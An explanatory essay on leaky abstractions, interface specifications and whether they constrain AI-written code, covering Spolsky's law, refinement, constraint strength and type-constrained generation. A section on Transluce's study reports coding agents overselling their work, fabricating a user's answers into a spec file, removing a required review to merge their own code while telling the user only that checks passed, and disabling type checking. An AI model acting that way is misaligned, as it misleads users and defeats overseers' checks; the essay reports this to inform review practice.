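# Leaky abstractions and AI-written code: can an interface specification constrain the implementation?

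## What is a leaky abstraction, and what does an interface promise?

An abstraction is a simplified picture of how software works, and it is leaky when it exposes some of the details it should hide. Programs are built in layers, and each layer hides details from the one above it. For example, a programmer writing a word processor can ask the layer below to save a file in a folder without thinking about magnetic platters or which part of the disk is free. This usually works. But if the folder is on another machine with a bad network connection, saving might take a minute, and the programmer then has to learn about networks.

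The programmer Joel Spolsky stated this experience as a law in 2002, and programmers have quoted and disputed it ever since. The law is now relevant to coding agents (AI models that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human intervention). These agents can produce everything behind a boundary that a person has described, and often nobody reads the result. The person's control then depends heavily on what the description covers and what can get past it.

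### Interfaces, contracts and the code behind them

Online services commonly cap how much any one customer can ask of them, and the part that does the capping is a rate limiter. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides, describes one built on a standard design, the token bucket, in which clients spend tokens to make requests. A simplified version has a single operation, take(client, n). The caller names a client and a number of tokens and gets back yes or no, under these rules:

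- Each client has its own balance. It starts at 10 tokens and never goes above 10.
- The balance refills at one token per second.
- If the balance is at least n, the answer is yes and n tokens come off the balance. Otherwise the answer is no and the balance stays where it was.

If a client with a full balance asks for 8, the answer is yes and 2 are left. If the client asks for 4 one second later, the answer is no because only 3 are available. The same request succeeds a second after that.

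An interface is what a piece of software shows its callers, which are usually other pieces of code. It consists of the operations they may use and the promises that come with them. The implementation is the code behind the interface that does the work. It might keep the balances in one machine's memory or in a database shared by forty machines, and it might run to ten lines or a thousand. Callers should not have to care about these details. *Open Implementation Design Guidelines* defines an interface as the set of assumptions that a programmer using a module may make about its behaviour. This definition rightly emphasises what callers can rely on, which matters more than the name "take" and its two parameters.

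A specification is a statement, formal or informal, of which behaviours an implementation may have. The three rules above are an informal specification. A contract is a specification of one operation, made up of a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which will hold after it. MIT's *Reading 5* (2026), from a course on software construction, uses the example of an operation that looks up a value in a list. The precondition is that the value occurs somewhere in the list, and the postcondition is that the operation returns a position where it occurs. If a caller searches for a value that isn't in the list, the precondition is broken and the contract no longer restricts what the operation returns.

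The rules for `take` amount to a postcondition with no precondition. They don't specify whether a caller may ask for zero tokens or a negative number, and UT Austin raises the same question about the original.

Programmers write specifications down because otherwise each may assume a different one. According to MIT's *Reading 6, Part 1* (2017), many of the nastiest bugs come from such misunderstandings at the interface between two pieces of code. A written specification also helps to settle whose code is at fault. Its main benefit is that callers can use the code without reading the implementation.

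### What it means to satisfy a specification

A University of Washington lecture on comparing specifications gives the definition that everything else rests on. An implementation P satisfies a specification S when S permits every behaviour of P. In symbols:

behaviours(P) ⊆ allowed(S)

When the lookup operation searches the list 7, 4, 7 for 7, the contract allows two answers, the first position and the third. One implementation searches from the front and returns the first. Another searches from the back and returns the third. Another picks between the two at random. All of them satisfy the contract, because every answer they can return is one the contract allows. Code that returns the second position even once in a million runs does not satisfy it.

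The inclusion runs in one direction only. An implementation need not show every behaviour that the specification allows, so its author has room to choose, and the caller has no say in the choice. MIT pictures a specification as a region in the space of all possible programs, and as a firewall: callers know that the implementation lies somewhere inside the region, and nothing about where. (They may come to rely on where it happens to lie all the same, a habit that programmers know as Hyrum's law.)

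It also follows that "the program is correct" means nothing until someone names the specification, though people often say it, according to the University of Washington lecture. When the program and the specification disagree, either or both may be wrong.

The rate limiter needs slightly more care than the lookup because it keeps state between calls. The same call can get a yes now and a no a second later, so a list of permitted answers for each input isn't enough. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, treat a behaviour as a whole sequence of states, and a specification as the set of sequences it permits. One specification then implements another if the second allows every externally visible behaviour that the first allows, which is the same inclusion as for the lookup, applied to sequences instead of single answers.

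That definition covers only externally visible behavior, and the balance in the rules for take is not externally visible. Callers see only yeses and noes, and the balance is a convenient way to describe which sequences of them are acceptable. Suppose a programmer instead stores, for each client, the time at which that client would be back to 10 tokens. A client five seconds short of that time has 5 tokens, and taking 3 moves the time three seconds later. Callers could not tell that this program stores no balance. Abadi and Lamport make the general point with a queue. A natural description of a queue lists the elements now in it, but the specification constrains only what can be observed from outside.

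Jim Saxe's review at the front of their report illustrates this with a customer who orders a box with a certain circuit inside. The manufacturer instead delivers a sealed brick of epoxy with the right number of wires sticking out and a different circuit inside. If the substitute can do nothing on those wires that the original couldn't also have done, the customer can't detect the swap without breaking the brick open.

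If the brick gets hot enough to scorch the desk, the customer will notice, even though the signals on the wires are still correct.

### Spolsky's law

Spolsky published *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* on his website, Joel on Software, in November 2002. The main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP runs on top of another protocol, IP, which may lose data, damage it or deliver it out of order. TCP still provides a reliable stream. It numbers the data to detect gaps, attaches checksums to detect damage, and resends whatever is lost. A program that uses TCP can behave as if the network never lost anything.

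TCP can hide the problems of the underlying network only up to a point. Spolsky writes that if the network cable is cut, nothing arrives, and TCP can do nothing about it. If the computer is connected to an overloaded hub (a box that connects several machines to one network), everything arrives, but very slowly. He generalizes from these examples to a law: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

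Spolsky gives other examples. A program can add up a large table of numbers by row or by column. The arithmetic is the same, but one direction may take far longer because it forces the machine to keep fetching memory from the disk. SQL, the language programs use to query databases, is meant to let a programmer describe the wanted result and leave the procedure to the database. Yet some queries run thousands of times slower than logically equivalent ones. On some database servers, a query that asks for a=b and b=c runs much faster if the programmer adds "and a=c", which the first two conditions already imply.

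Network file systems such as NFS let a program treat a file on another machine as if it were on its own disk, but this abstraction leaks when the file server goes down. Suppose an administrator keeps users' home directories on such a system, and one user's directory contains a file that tells the mail program to forward all mail elsewhere. If the server is down, the mail program doesn't find the file and fails to forward the user's messages.

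C++ strings are a more ordinary example. The language's string libraries let programmers join two pieces of text with a plus sign. This works for a string variable and a piece of quoted text but fails for two pieces of quoted text, because C++ treats quoted text as the address of some characters in memory. To understand the error, a beginner has to learn about memory addresses, which the string library was meant to make unnecessary.

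Spolsky's main complaint is that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", since anyone who has to deal with a leak must understand the layer it came from. He applies this to code-generation tools too.

Gregor Kiczales, of the Xerox PARC research laboratory, had made the same complaint ten years earlier in *Towards a New Model of Abstraction in Software Engineering*, a 1992 paper that Embedded Artistry excerpts at length. He wrote that software engineering rests on the idea that an abstraction hides the code beneath it, and that experience shows this is "not generally possible".

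Kiczales also explained better than Spolsky why abstractions leak. In a talk two years later, Kiczales (1994) asked the audience to imagine a spreadsheet made of 100 small windows, one per cell. Every window system provides boxes on a screen that a user can click on and type in, which is what the spreadsheet needs. The spreadsheet would take very little code, but it would probably be too slow to use. Whoever built the window system had to decide whether a window should be a heavy object that stores a lot of information about itself or a light one that stores little. Almost everyone chooses heavy windows, which work well in an ordinary program with a few windows but badly in the spreadsheet. No choice suits all callers, and the interface hides which one the builder made even though it still affects them.

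They then work around it in their own code. Kiczales, who had worked on CLOS, an extension of the Lisp programming language, estimated that it could be implemented in 10 to 20 pages of code. The real version took 350 because it had to be fast. The remedy in both the paper and the talk is a second interface, alongside the ordinary one, that lets callers adjust the underlying choices without taking over the whole implementation. Kiczales argued that documenting how heavy the windows are would not be enough, because it wouldn't make them lighter.

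### Broken promises and gaps

Spolsky's two examples of a leak in TCP, the chewed cable and the overloaded hub, are different kinds of failure. When the cable is cut, the message does not arrive, even though Spolsky opens the essay by promising that it will. When the hub is overloaded, the message arrives complete and in order, but slowly. TCP has done everything required of it, and the user is still unhappy because nobody promised anything about speed.

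In terms of the inclusion above, a broken promise is a behaviour outside the allowed set, and a gap is a behaviour inside it that still causes problems for callers. A rate limiter that returns yes to a client with no tokens breaks its third rule. One that takes four seconds to return each answer breaks none of the rules, but would make any website that used it very slow. Fixing a broken promise requires a change to the code, while fixing a gap requires changing the specification first, because the code already meets it.

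Most of Spolsky's examples are gaps in the specification. The table of numbers gives the right total and the SQL query returns the right rows, but neither specification covers running time.

Even the cable is not clearly a case of a broken promise, because that depends on whose description of TCP counts. Spolsky admits that his opening description was a fib. The current TCP standard, *RFC 9293*, edited by Eddy, describes a reliable, in-order service but also says that if data does not get through within a timeout, by default five minutes, TCP aborts the connection. A programmer who had read that far could prepare for the cable failing. Similarly, no C++ string library's interface included joining two pieces of quoted text; programmers assumed it would work because strings seemed as easy to use as numbers. Many broken promises are ones that callers inferred from a summary or a name.

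Remote files are the worst case, and an older paper examines them more deeply than Spolsky does. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) describes what happened when the designers of NFS put a network behind the ordinary file operations (open, read, write, close). On a local disk, an error from one of these was rare and usually meant catastrophe, so programs made little allowance for it. On a network, one machine can fail while the others keep running, and the old interface had no way to express that. Administrators had to choose between two settings. Under one, the program gets an error whenever the server is unreachable, and a program written without such errors in mind can easily corrupt its files. Under the other, which nearly everyone chose, the program freezes until the server comes back.

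Waldo and colleagues argue that better code could not have fixed this, and give an example. A program puts jobs in a queue on another machine. Sometimes the queue responds slowly and the program gives up and crashes, so its author makes it retry until it succeeds. Some jobs then run several times, because the earlier attempts had reached the queue and only the replies were lost. The author demands that the vendor make the queue discard duplicates, but the queue can't identify them. Two identical entries might be one job sent twice or two separate jobs that look alike, and the interface has no field for a request number that would distinguish them. An implementation can only use the information that the interface lets callers pass.

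How much a gap slows a program is hard to guess from the specification. A former Microsoft Office engineer, writing on HackerNoon, recalls a version of Excel that checked a file's modification time after every save. On a local disk, the check took almost no time. Over one remote protocol, the layer underneath always returned the correct time, but it did so by downloading the entire file, so each save uploaded the file and then downloaded it again to read a single 64-bit number. In Word 2003, 5 percent of all hangs came from one call that checked whether a file existed before Word showed the list of recent documents.

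An author can include such things in a specification. Carnegie Mellon's *Designing Interface Specifications* (2026) defines a specification as a statement of a desired behaviour or a quality attribute, and speed is a quality attribute. If the rate limiter's rules included "every call returns within five milliseconds", the four-second answer, which the current rules allow, would violate them. But the author has to think of the requirement first, and very few people who specify a call for reading a file's timestamp would think to forbid downloading the file.

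### Is the law any good?

The law has an obvious weakness, as the same HackerNoon author points out, because Spolsky can dismiss any abstraction that doesn't leak as trivial. The phrase "to some degree" gives him even more room. This is a fair complaint about the law as worded, and it helps to split the law into two claims. The first is that a program will sometimes do something its written specification forbids. That is either true or false of a given program, and for some programs it may well be false. The second is that a program will have some effect that its specification omits and that somebody might mind. That is hardly in doubt, because every computation takes time and memory and draws power. Read the second way, the law is close to a truism, though it evidently could have helped the builders of Excel.

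Other critics offer counterexamples. Jeff Atwood's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, on the blog Coding Horror, opens with a passage that calls the law "overly dogmatic" and cites big-integer arithmetic. A processor multiplies numbers only up to a fixed size, but big-integer libraries handle numbers of any length by breaking them into pieces, and the product is the same whatever the processor supports natively. *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated* (Ediger, 2022) makes the more general claim that some abstractions are "completely watertight in the ways that matter". Programmers who use ordinary memory chips, or the locks that keep two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, rarely need to worry about how these work underneath.

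Both seem right about results. Big-integer arithmetic leaks only in speed and memory use, which most callers can ignore. But "the ways that matter" depend on the caller. Much of cryptography uses big integers, and if a multiplication takes slightly longer with some secret keys than with others, an attacker who can time it precisely can work out part of the key, even though every product is correct. Ediger lists timing among the ways cryptographic code reveals secrets, and notes that whoever specified the problem may never have considered it.

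Hardly anyone rejects abstraction because it leaks. Atwood measured one leak on his own website, Stack Overflow, where a tool that turns ordinary code into SQL took 827 milliseconds to fetch the 48 most recent questions. Fetching only their identification numbers took 260 milliseconds. Looking up the 48 full records one at a time, at 3 milliseconds each, would bring the total to 404, about half the time needed to fetch them all at once. Atwood calls the tool a failed abstraction, but he says virtually all good abstractions are, and he still uses it. He judges an abstraction by whether programmers are better off with it than without it, and even quite leaky ones pass that test easily. Where measurements show a problem, he writes the SQL by hand. He can do that because he knows what the database is doing, which he considers a requirement for anyone who wants to understand why a program is slow.

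## Is asking a model for code one more leaky abstraction?

Spolsky discussed code generators in 2002. Joel on Software says that whenever a new one appears, many people advise others to "learn how to do it manually first" and then use the tool to save time. Spolsky thought the advice was sound because a generator leaks like any other abstraction, and the only remedy is to learn what it hides. Willison (2002), in *Leaky abstractions*, also quotes the paradox that follows, which is that better tools make it harder to become a proficient programmer.

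A model that writes programs on request is a code generator, so the advice seems to carry over. If a model writes a rate limiter and the limiter blocks a paying customer, somebody has to know how token buckets work. A common reply is that hardly any programmers check the machine code that a compiler produces from their source code, either. Perhaps prompts now play the role of source code, and the code a model writes needs no more checking than machine code does.

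### A prompt is not source code

Source code has a meaning that doesn't depend on any particular compiler. The language's standard defines what each construct does, so programmers can work out what a program should print without running it. Keles, a programmer who has worked on using models to optimize code, writes that "there are no executable semantics of a prompt." Prompting hides whatever the person doesn't specify, which Keles considers both its main selling point and its greatest weakness. For example, "Write a rate limiter that allows bursts of ten" could reasonably mean a balance that refills steadily or a counter that resets to ten every minute, and the choice is left to the model.

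Language standards leave things open too. The C standard lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments, and it doesn't require any particular speed. But a C programmer can look up much of what the standard leaves to the compiler. Nobody has written down what a prompt leaves to the model, so in behaviours(P) ⊆ allowed(S), allowed(S) is undefined until somebody decides which readings of the prompt are acceptable.

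The essay *The Specification Spectrum* objects that programmers have always worked this way. They install a library based on a short README file, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions, and its maintainers may change it within days. A programmer using a library has to guess how the code behaves, whereas a model given a prompt has to infer what the person wants. The objection is partly fair, but the library already exists, so a programmer who is unsure can run it or read it. It is much harder to check what a person meant by a prompt, and sometimes there is no answer to find because the person never considered a case such as a request for minus three tokens.

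The inconsistency of models matters less than people often suggest. As Keles notes, the same prompt can produce different programs depending on the model, the context and the random number generator. One version of a compiler with the same settings, by contrast, normally turns the same file into the same machine code. But a lookup operation that picks at random between two correct positions still satisfies its contract, and ten different rate limiters from ten runs would all be fine if they all obeyed the rules. Consistent output can also be wrong, since a model with its randomness switched off could return the same incorrect program every time. Few people mind that compiler upgrades change the machine code of entire programs.

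Programmers can leave machine code unread because compiler developers promise that it will do what the language standard requires of the source. The promise is informal, since the licence usually disclaims everything, but if the code is wrong, a programmer can show the developers the source, the standard and the output, and they will normally accept that the fault is theirs. Compilers do contain such bugs, which testers find by differential testing, giving the same program to several compilers and looking for disagreements. Nobody offers a comparable promise for prompts, and nobody could without first settling what each prompt means, so the comparison with compilers fails here.

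So asking a model for code does leak, but "leaky" understates the problem, because a prompt comes with no definite guarantee, not even one that mostly holds, as TCP's does.

Prompts also increasingly come from other models rather than directly from people. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in a talk that in most Claude Code sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting" (Fortune, 2026). He said he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning and manages tens of thousands on some days. Models may therefore reword a person's request several times before any code is written, adding their own guesses each time.

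### The prompt and the interface

In the abstraction discussed so far, the prompt stands for the code and the person treats the program as a detail. But the finished code also sits behind an interface such as take(client, n), which callers use without looking inside. This second abstraction is an ordinary one and has none of the defects just described, because the finished code is a program in a language with a defined meaning. Whether it satisfies the limiter's three rules doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

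An interface specification can determine which programs are acceptable, whether a person or a model wrote them, but it won't make a prompt clearer or a model more consistent.

Keles reaches a similar conclusion and proposes using programs instead of prompts as the source. A model might translate an existing library into another language or make it faster, and a tester would then run the old and new versions on the same inputs. The old program serves as the specification. No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input, but a disagreement is easy to recognize when a test finds one.

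Asking a model for code does change who has seen it. A programmer who writes a rate limiter by hand has read it at least once, but one who asks a model for it may not have.

### Does anyone still have to read the code?

In spec-driven development, a person writes a specification of what the software should do, and agents write the code from it. If the result is wrong, the person corrects the specification and the agents try again. People maintain the specification and treat the code as something they can regenerate.

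In a thread that Rentier Digital dates to July 17, 2026, Cherny described a path in this direction, with five steps of AI adoption numbered from zero. At step 0, people don't use AI for anything that matters. At step 1, a person works with one agent, and at step 2 they run five to ten at once, each on its own copy of the code. From step 3 onwards, people move from reviewing code to improving the specifications and background material that the agents receive. When something goes wrong, they ask what context the model was missing. Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and himself at step 4. He added that agents need ways to verify their own work from end to end, and that a team should establish that it can trust this process before it moves up a step.

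The case for moving up a level of abstraction rests largely on the volume of code. According to Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, companies size their security teams for the amount of code that people write, so when agents multiply the output, either the review queue grows or code ships without enough review. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes replacing the human reader with evidence that the agent itself can produce, such as passing tests, correct types and screenshots.

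Even at Anthropic, though, a written specification doesn't always come first. *Running an AI-native engineering org* reports that the Claude Code team wrote a six-month roadmap that was out of date by month three. The team has since shifted from design documents towards prototypes and discussions of proposed code changes. A prototype can show people what they want, but judging it still requires an independent standard.

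Many programmers still read all the code a model writes for them. ezyang (2026) reads every line before submitting it, imagines having to write it, questions anything surprising, and admits that this step is the bottleneck. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that people can't delegate their understanding to AI. He makes three exceptions where nobody needs to read the code: proofs of concept, personal software, and cyber attacks, where the risk falls on somebody else. Some readers thought an earlier post by Charity Majors told everyone to start shipping unread code immediately, which she denies in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (Majors, 2026).

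The most developed argument for reading the code comes from AI safety research. It starts from Jan Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, whose results are easy to check, and fuzzy ones. Contest programming is crisp because an automatic checker can test whether a solution is correct. Real specifications, however, leave out much of what their writers want. They describe security and performance requirements only in general terms, and the trade-offs between the two may become visible only to someone working on the details of the design. Deciding whether a program satisfies such a specification therefore takes judgement.

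Suppose a laboratory has agents try many training techniques and keeps those that raise a certain score. If the code that computes the score has a bug, some techniques will look better than they are, and the laboratory will discard some good ones. The tests may all pass, because they check that data flows through the program properly and nobody wrote one for this bug. More rounds of testing and correction won't help much, since they remove only the errors that show up in tests and scores. SpecBench, a benchmark that keeps some of its tests from the agent, is meant to measure the errors that remain. Researchers also tend to investigate disappointing results harder than pleasing ones, so errors that make a technique look better last longest.

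*The Specification Spectrum* contains an accidental example of how much a specification can omit. The essay recommends property-based testing, in which a programmer states something that should hold for all inputs and a tool tries thousands of random ones. Its sample test for a sorting function checks that no element of the result is larger than the next. A function that returns an empty list every time passes this test. (The two ordinary tests that the essay wants to improve on would have caught it.)

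Nobody who read that function would accept it. Readers bring requirements that nobody wrote down, such as that sorting a list shouldn't destroy its contents, and ezyang's moments of surprise are a way of finding them. A test or a proof can check only stated requirements. I think this is the best reason to read code, and it applies to most specifications people actually write.

It is weaker for the rate limiter, whose three rules a program can check against millions of calls. It is also weaker when someone has written the specification in a formal language, because software can then check a proof that the code satisfies it. But *The Specification Spectrum* warns that for a messy real-world application, a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. People who write code by hand work out what they want as they go. If a model writes the code,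 they have to do that thinking at another stage, and they may not do it at all.

### What the overselling figures measure

Someone who doesn't read the code depends on the agent's account of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research laboratory Transluce, covers about 8,600 real sessions. It reports that the agent's account was too favorable in 34.7 percent of the transcripts in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions, and in 5.7 percent of Transluce's internal transcripts. Those who want people to keep reading the code cite these figures.

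Transluce counts a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was materially better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence in the transcript supports. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive. For example, a session counts if the agent writes "all tests pass" without having run any. Admitting that it didn't run them isn't overselling. One misleading claim is enough, even if it's about a side issue or the agent later corrects it.

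The researchers used the model Claude Fable to turn their description into detailed instructions for a judge, then reviewed the instructions and rewrote them where needed. They tested them on 100 random sessions and compared some of the verdicts with their own labels. A second model, Opus 5, judged the transcripts. For every session it marked as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case that no overselling had occurred, then decided whether to overturn the verdict.

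Most of the cases were mild. Severe ones made up 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's own. In one borderline case, which Transluce counted but did not rate as severe, an agent added a link to a website's sidebar, couldn't see the page because it was behind a login, and still listed the link under "Verified working". In a severe case that bears directly on spec-driven development, an agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned a blank sixteen times, so the agent made up the user's choices and saved them as decisions. The file was in effect a made-up specification, and code that satisfied it perfectly would still have been wrong.

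The 34.7 percent doesn't measure how many sessions produced bad code, since a program can be correct even if nobody ran its tests. The figure also depends mostly on a single judge, because GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed only the severe cases as a second judge. Nearly four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the main judge. Transluce warns against comparing models on this data because each was used for different work, and the same caution applies to the sixfold difference between the two collections.

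The idea for the study came from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, in which Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in his own work. He notes that he often gives agents difficult, hard-to-check tasks and leaves them unattended, which probably makes the problem more common. Cherny's later steps also leave agents unattended for longer, so the rates for ordinary sessions may understate how common the problem is there.

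Transluce also found agents weakening a check on their work without permission in 14.7 percent of SWE-chat sessions and 0.7 percent of its own sessions. In one session, the repository required an approving review before anyone could merge code into the main version. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own work, and put the requirement back. It told the user only that the automatic checks had passed and that it was merging. Another agent was working in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks types. It wrote a loop that added a line to files in two directories so that the type checker would skip them.

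### Asked for, checked or made impossible

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank the strength of constraints by what stands in the way of breaking them. They studied programs that call a model while running and act on its reply, so the model remains part of the implementation. They examined 496 such calls in 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 5,017 constraints.

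| Level | How the constraint works | What can break it | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt states the rule and nothing checks it | A mistake by the model, or text that an attacker plants in its input | 21.9% |
| Code-checked | Ordinary code tests for violations and rejects or repairs them | A bug in the check | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | The model has no access to what it would need to break the rule | Nothing, as long as the access stays withheld | 7.6% |

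A developer who doesn't want a model to delete files can put that rule in the prompt, write code that inspects each command and blocks deletions, or give the model no command that deletes anything.

Among constraints on the request itself, such as instructions and output formats, 67 percent appeared only in the prompt. Code could easily have checked some of them. One trading system's prompt limits the model to eight market indicators and requires their exact names, but the system's code checks only that the reply calls a tool.

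Code checks a large share of the constraints, but few calls have all the constraints they need. Weng and colleagues had one AI agent describe what each call was for, and a second, which never saw the code, work out which constraints the call needed. A third agent extracted the constraints that the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. All four ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but each saw only the material for its own step, and human reviewers checked every step. Although 82 percent of the calls had code checks both before and after them, only 5.3 percent met all the constraints they needed. Other analysts might have drawn up somewhat different lists, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

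Programs often check the form of a model's reply but not its meaning. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, uses a model to check whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". If the model answers "no" in lower case, or refuses to answer, STORM approves the topic.

Developers rarely used the strongest level, withheld access, even where a constraint called for it. Only 25 percent of those constraints had it, and 40 percent had a code check instead. The researchers also triggered 38 weaknesses in running systems. Small changes to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases but completely closed only 23 of the weaknesses. Just labelling untrusted text in the prompt worked in only some cases.

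The same ranking applies to code that a model writes. "Don't write to the disk" in the prompt for a rate limiter is a request. A test that looks for stray files is a check, but it covers only the runs somebody tests. If the limiter runs in a process with no access to the disk, it can't write there, whatever code the model produced and whether or not anyone has read it. Programmers can also use capabilities to control access within a program. A capability is an unforgeable value that code must hold before it can use a resource such as a file or the network.

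Coding agents complicate the middle level of Weng and colleagues' ranking, where only a bug in the check can defeat a code-checked constraint. That makes sense when the model only supplies replies, but a coding agent can often edit the check itself, as the one that switched off type checking did. A test in a file the agent can rewrite is not much stronger than a request in the prompt, and the remedy is to deny the agent write access to that file.

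## What can a typed interface rule out?

Most programming languages can check part of an interface automatically by means of types. A type is a kind of value, such as whole numbers, pieces of text or the two truth values. An operation's signature lists the types it accepts and the type it returns. For the rate limiter, it might be:

take(client: Text, n: Int): Bool

A type checker, normally part of the compiler, examines the implementation before it runs. If one branch returns text where the signature requires a yes-or-no value, the checker rejects the program. In the ranking of constraints by strength, type checking is a check by ordinary code, but unlike a test it covers every input, because the checker analyzes the source code without running it.

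A signature is therefore a specification that a machine enforces. Some signatures rule out almost nothing that matters, and others rule out nearly everything.

### Counting what a signature permits

The signature Bool → Bool describes a function that takes a truth value and returns one. Exactly four total functions (functions that return an answer for every input) have this signature. One returns its input unchanged, one flips it, one always returns true and one always returns false. In general, if A has a values and B has b values, there are bᵃ total functions from A to B, because each input can independently go to any of the b outputs.

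Suppose a rate limiter had only one client and its answer depended only on n, not on earlier calls. If n is a 32-bit integer, there are 2 to the power of 2³² possible functions, a number with about 1.3 billion digits. The real `take` also depends on earlier calls, which allows far more.

The signature rules out answers other than yes or no, and little else. A program that always answers yes type-checks, as does one that always answers no and one that serves only clients whose names begin with A.

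More precise types rule out more. If n's type allowed only positive whole numbers, no caller could request minus three tokens, a case the limiter's rules don't address. If the type of a refusal required the number of seconds to wait, an implementation could not omit that number, but it could still supply the wrong one.

### A signature that permits very little

Oddly, a signature can rule out much more when it is more general. Consider a function r that accepts a list of elements of any type X and returns a list of the same type:

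r : for every type X, List X → List X

A function that takes a list of any type and returns a list of the same type must use the same code for numbers, client names and types that nobody has defined yet. So it can't add two elements or compare them, since some types have no addition or comparison. It can't make up a new element either, because it has no way to make a value of an unknown type. It can only drop, repeat or rearrange the elements it was given. *Parametricity*, a chapter of Cambridge lecture notes, describes this as the dual of abstraction, because abstraction hides the implementation from the outside world, while parametricity hides the outside world from the implementation.

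The underlying theorem comes from Reynolds (1983), in *Types, Abstraction and Parametric Polymorphism*. It implies that a generic function behaves in related ways at every type. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, used it to derive facts about a function from its type alone. The paper opens with a trick: write down a generic function, reveal only its type, and Wadler will state a theorem that the function satisfies. For r, the theorem is

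map f (r xs) = r (map f xs)

Here xs is any list, f is any function on its elements, and map f applies f to each element. The equation means that applying map f before r gives the same result as applying it after r.

Suppose r reverses a list, xs is [7, 4, 9] and f multiplies a number by ten. Reversing xs gives [9, 4, 7], and multiplying each element by ten then gives [90, 40, 70]. The result is the same if we multiply first, which gives [70, 40, 90], and then reverse.

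Wadler's example of a function without this property keeps only the odd numbers in a list. Let xs be [1, 2, 3] and let f add one. Removing the even numbers first gives [1, 3], and adding one then gives [2, 4]. Adding one first gives [2, 3, 4], and removing the even numbers then gives [3]. This is consistent with the theorem, because the function has to inspect the list's elements, so it works only on lists of numbers and has a more specific type.

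The equation also makes tests more informative. Suppose a tester runs r on [1, 2, 3] and gets [3, 3, 1]. For any three things a, b and c, let f send 1 to a, 2 to b and 3 to c. Then

r [a, b, c] = r (map f [1, 2, 3]) = map f (r [1, 2, 3]) = map f [3, 3, 1] = [c, c, a]

One run has determined what r does to every list of three elements, whatever their type. Lists of four need another run, and r could behave differently on lists of a thousand. The type also doesn't determine which rearrangement is correct. The function that always returns an empty list, which passed a careless test for sorting, has this type too.

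### How code gets around the theorem

The argument depends on r being unable to inspect its elements. Reasonably Polymorphic's *Theorems for Free Redux* states that a generic function can't branch on the types it is used at, but many widely used languages allow this. Java and Scala code can test an element's type while the program runs and then cast the element, which tells the compiler to treat it as a value of another type. Written this way, r could return an empty list when the elements are numbers and leave all other lists alone. If f turns numbers into text, applying r to [1, 2] and then f to each element gives an empty list, but applying f first and then r gives a list of two pieces of text.

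Reflection causes the same problem. It lets running code look up classes, fields and methods by name, so r could search an unknown element for a field called "balance" and act on what it finds.

Programs that never finish are a subtler problem. Reasonably Polymorphic's *Theorems for Free* states the equation only for total f. Suppose r always returns an empty list and f loops forever. Applying r first gives an empty list, so f never runs. Applying f first never finishes in a language that computes arguments before using them. An r that loops forever also has the right type, because a function that never returns can have any return type. If looping counts as a possible outcome, Bool → Bool has nine functions instead of four, since each of the two inputs can lead to true, false or no answer. Functional programmers often reason as if every program terminated. Morris, in slides also titled *Parametricity*,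 quotes a paper by Danielsson, Hughes, Jansson and Gibbons that justifies this habit.

### Steering a model with types

Type checkers normally run on finished programs. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) used types to constrain code while a model was still writing it. In their TypeScript experiments, type errors caused 94 percent of the models' compile errors, and syntax errors caused 6 percent.

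A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. Mündler and colleagues added a check after each draw. If the text so far plus the new token could still become a well-typed program, the sampler keeps the token. Otherwise, it sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.

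In one of the paper's examples, a function has converted some text into a number called `num`, and CodeLlama 34B has just written `parseInt(num`, although `parseInt` requires text. Without the checker, the model continues with a comma and the argument 10, which doesn't compile. The checker rejects the comma, searches the operations available on numbers for a way to get text, finds `num.toString()`, and accepts the tokens that begin that call. CodeLlama then uses `num.toString()` and completes the program correctly.

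An ordinary type checker can't constrain a model's output token by token, because it only determines whether a complete program is well typed. The researchers had to write their own checker for a large part of TypeScript, in about 11,000 lines of Python. It rarely had to reject a token. For the smallest model, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4 percent of the time. The median time per task rose by 39 percent on one set of problems and 52 percent on the other.

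"Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models" tested six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on two standard collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, enforcing type rules during generation reduced compile errors by 74.8 percent on HumanEval and 56.0 percent on MBPP. Perfect enforcement of syntax alone would have removed only 9.0 and 4.8 percent.

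The number of programs that passed the problems' tests rose far less. The average relative gain was 3.5 percent for programs written from scratch, 5.0 percent for translations from Python, and 37.0 percent for repairs, where every task started from a program that didn't compile.

Most of the difference arises because few of the failures were compile errors. Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, made 636 attempts at the HumanEval problems. Of these, 17 (under 3 percent) failed to compile, while about 20 percent failed the tests. Even if types had turned all 17 into correct programs, most of the failures would have remained. The pass rate actually rose by 2.2 percentage points, from 79.6 to 81.8 percent. Better models make fewer type errors, so they have even less to gain from types.

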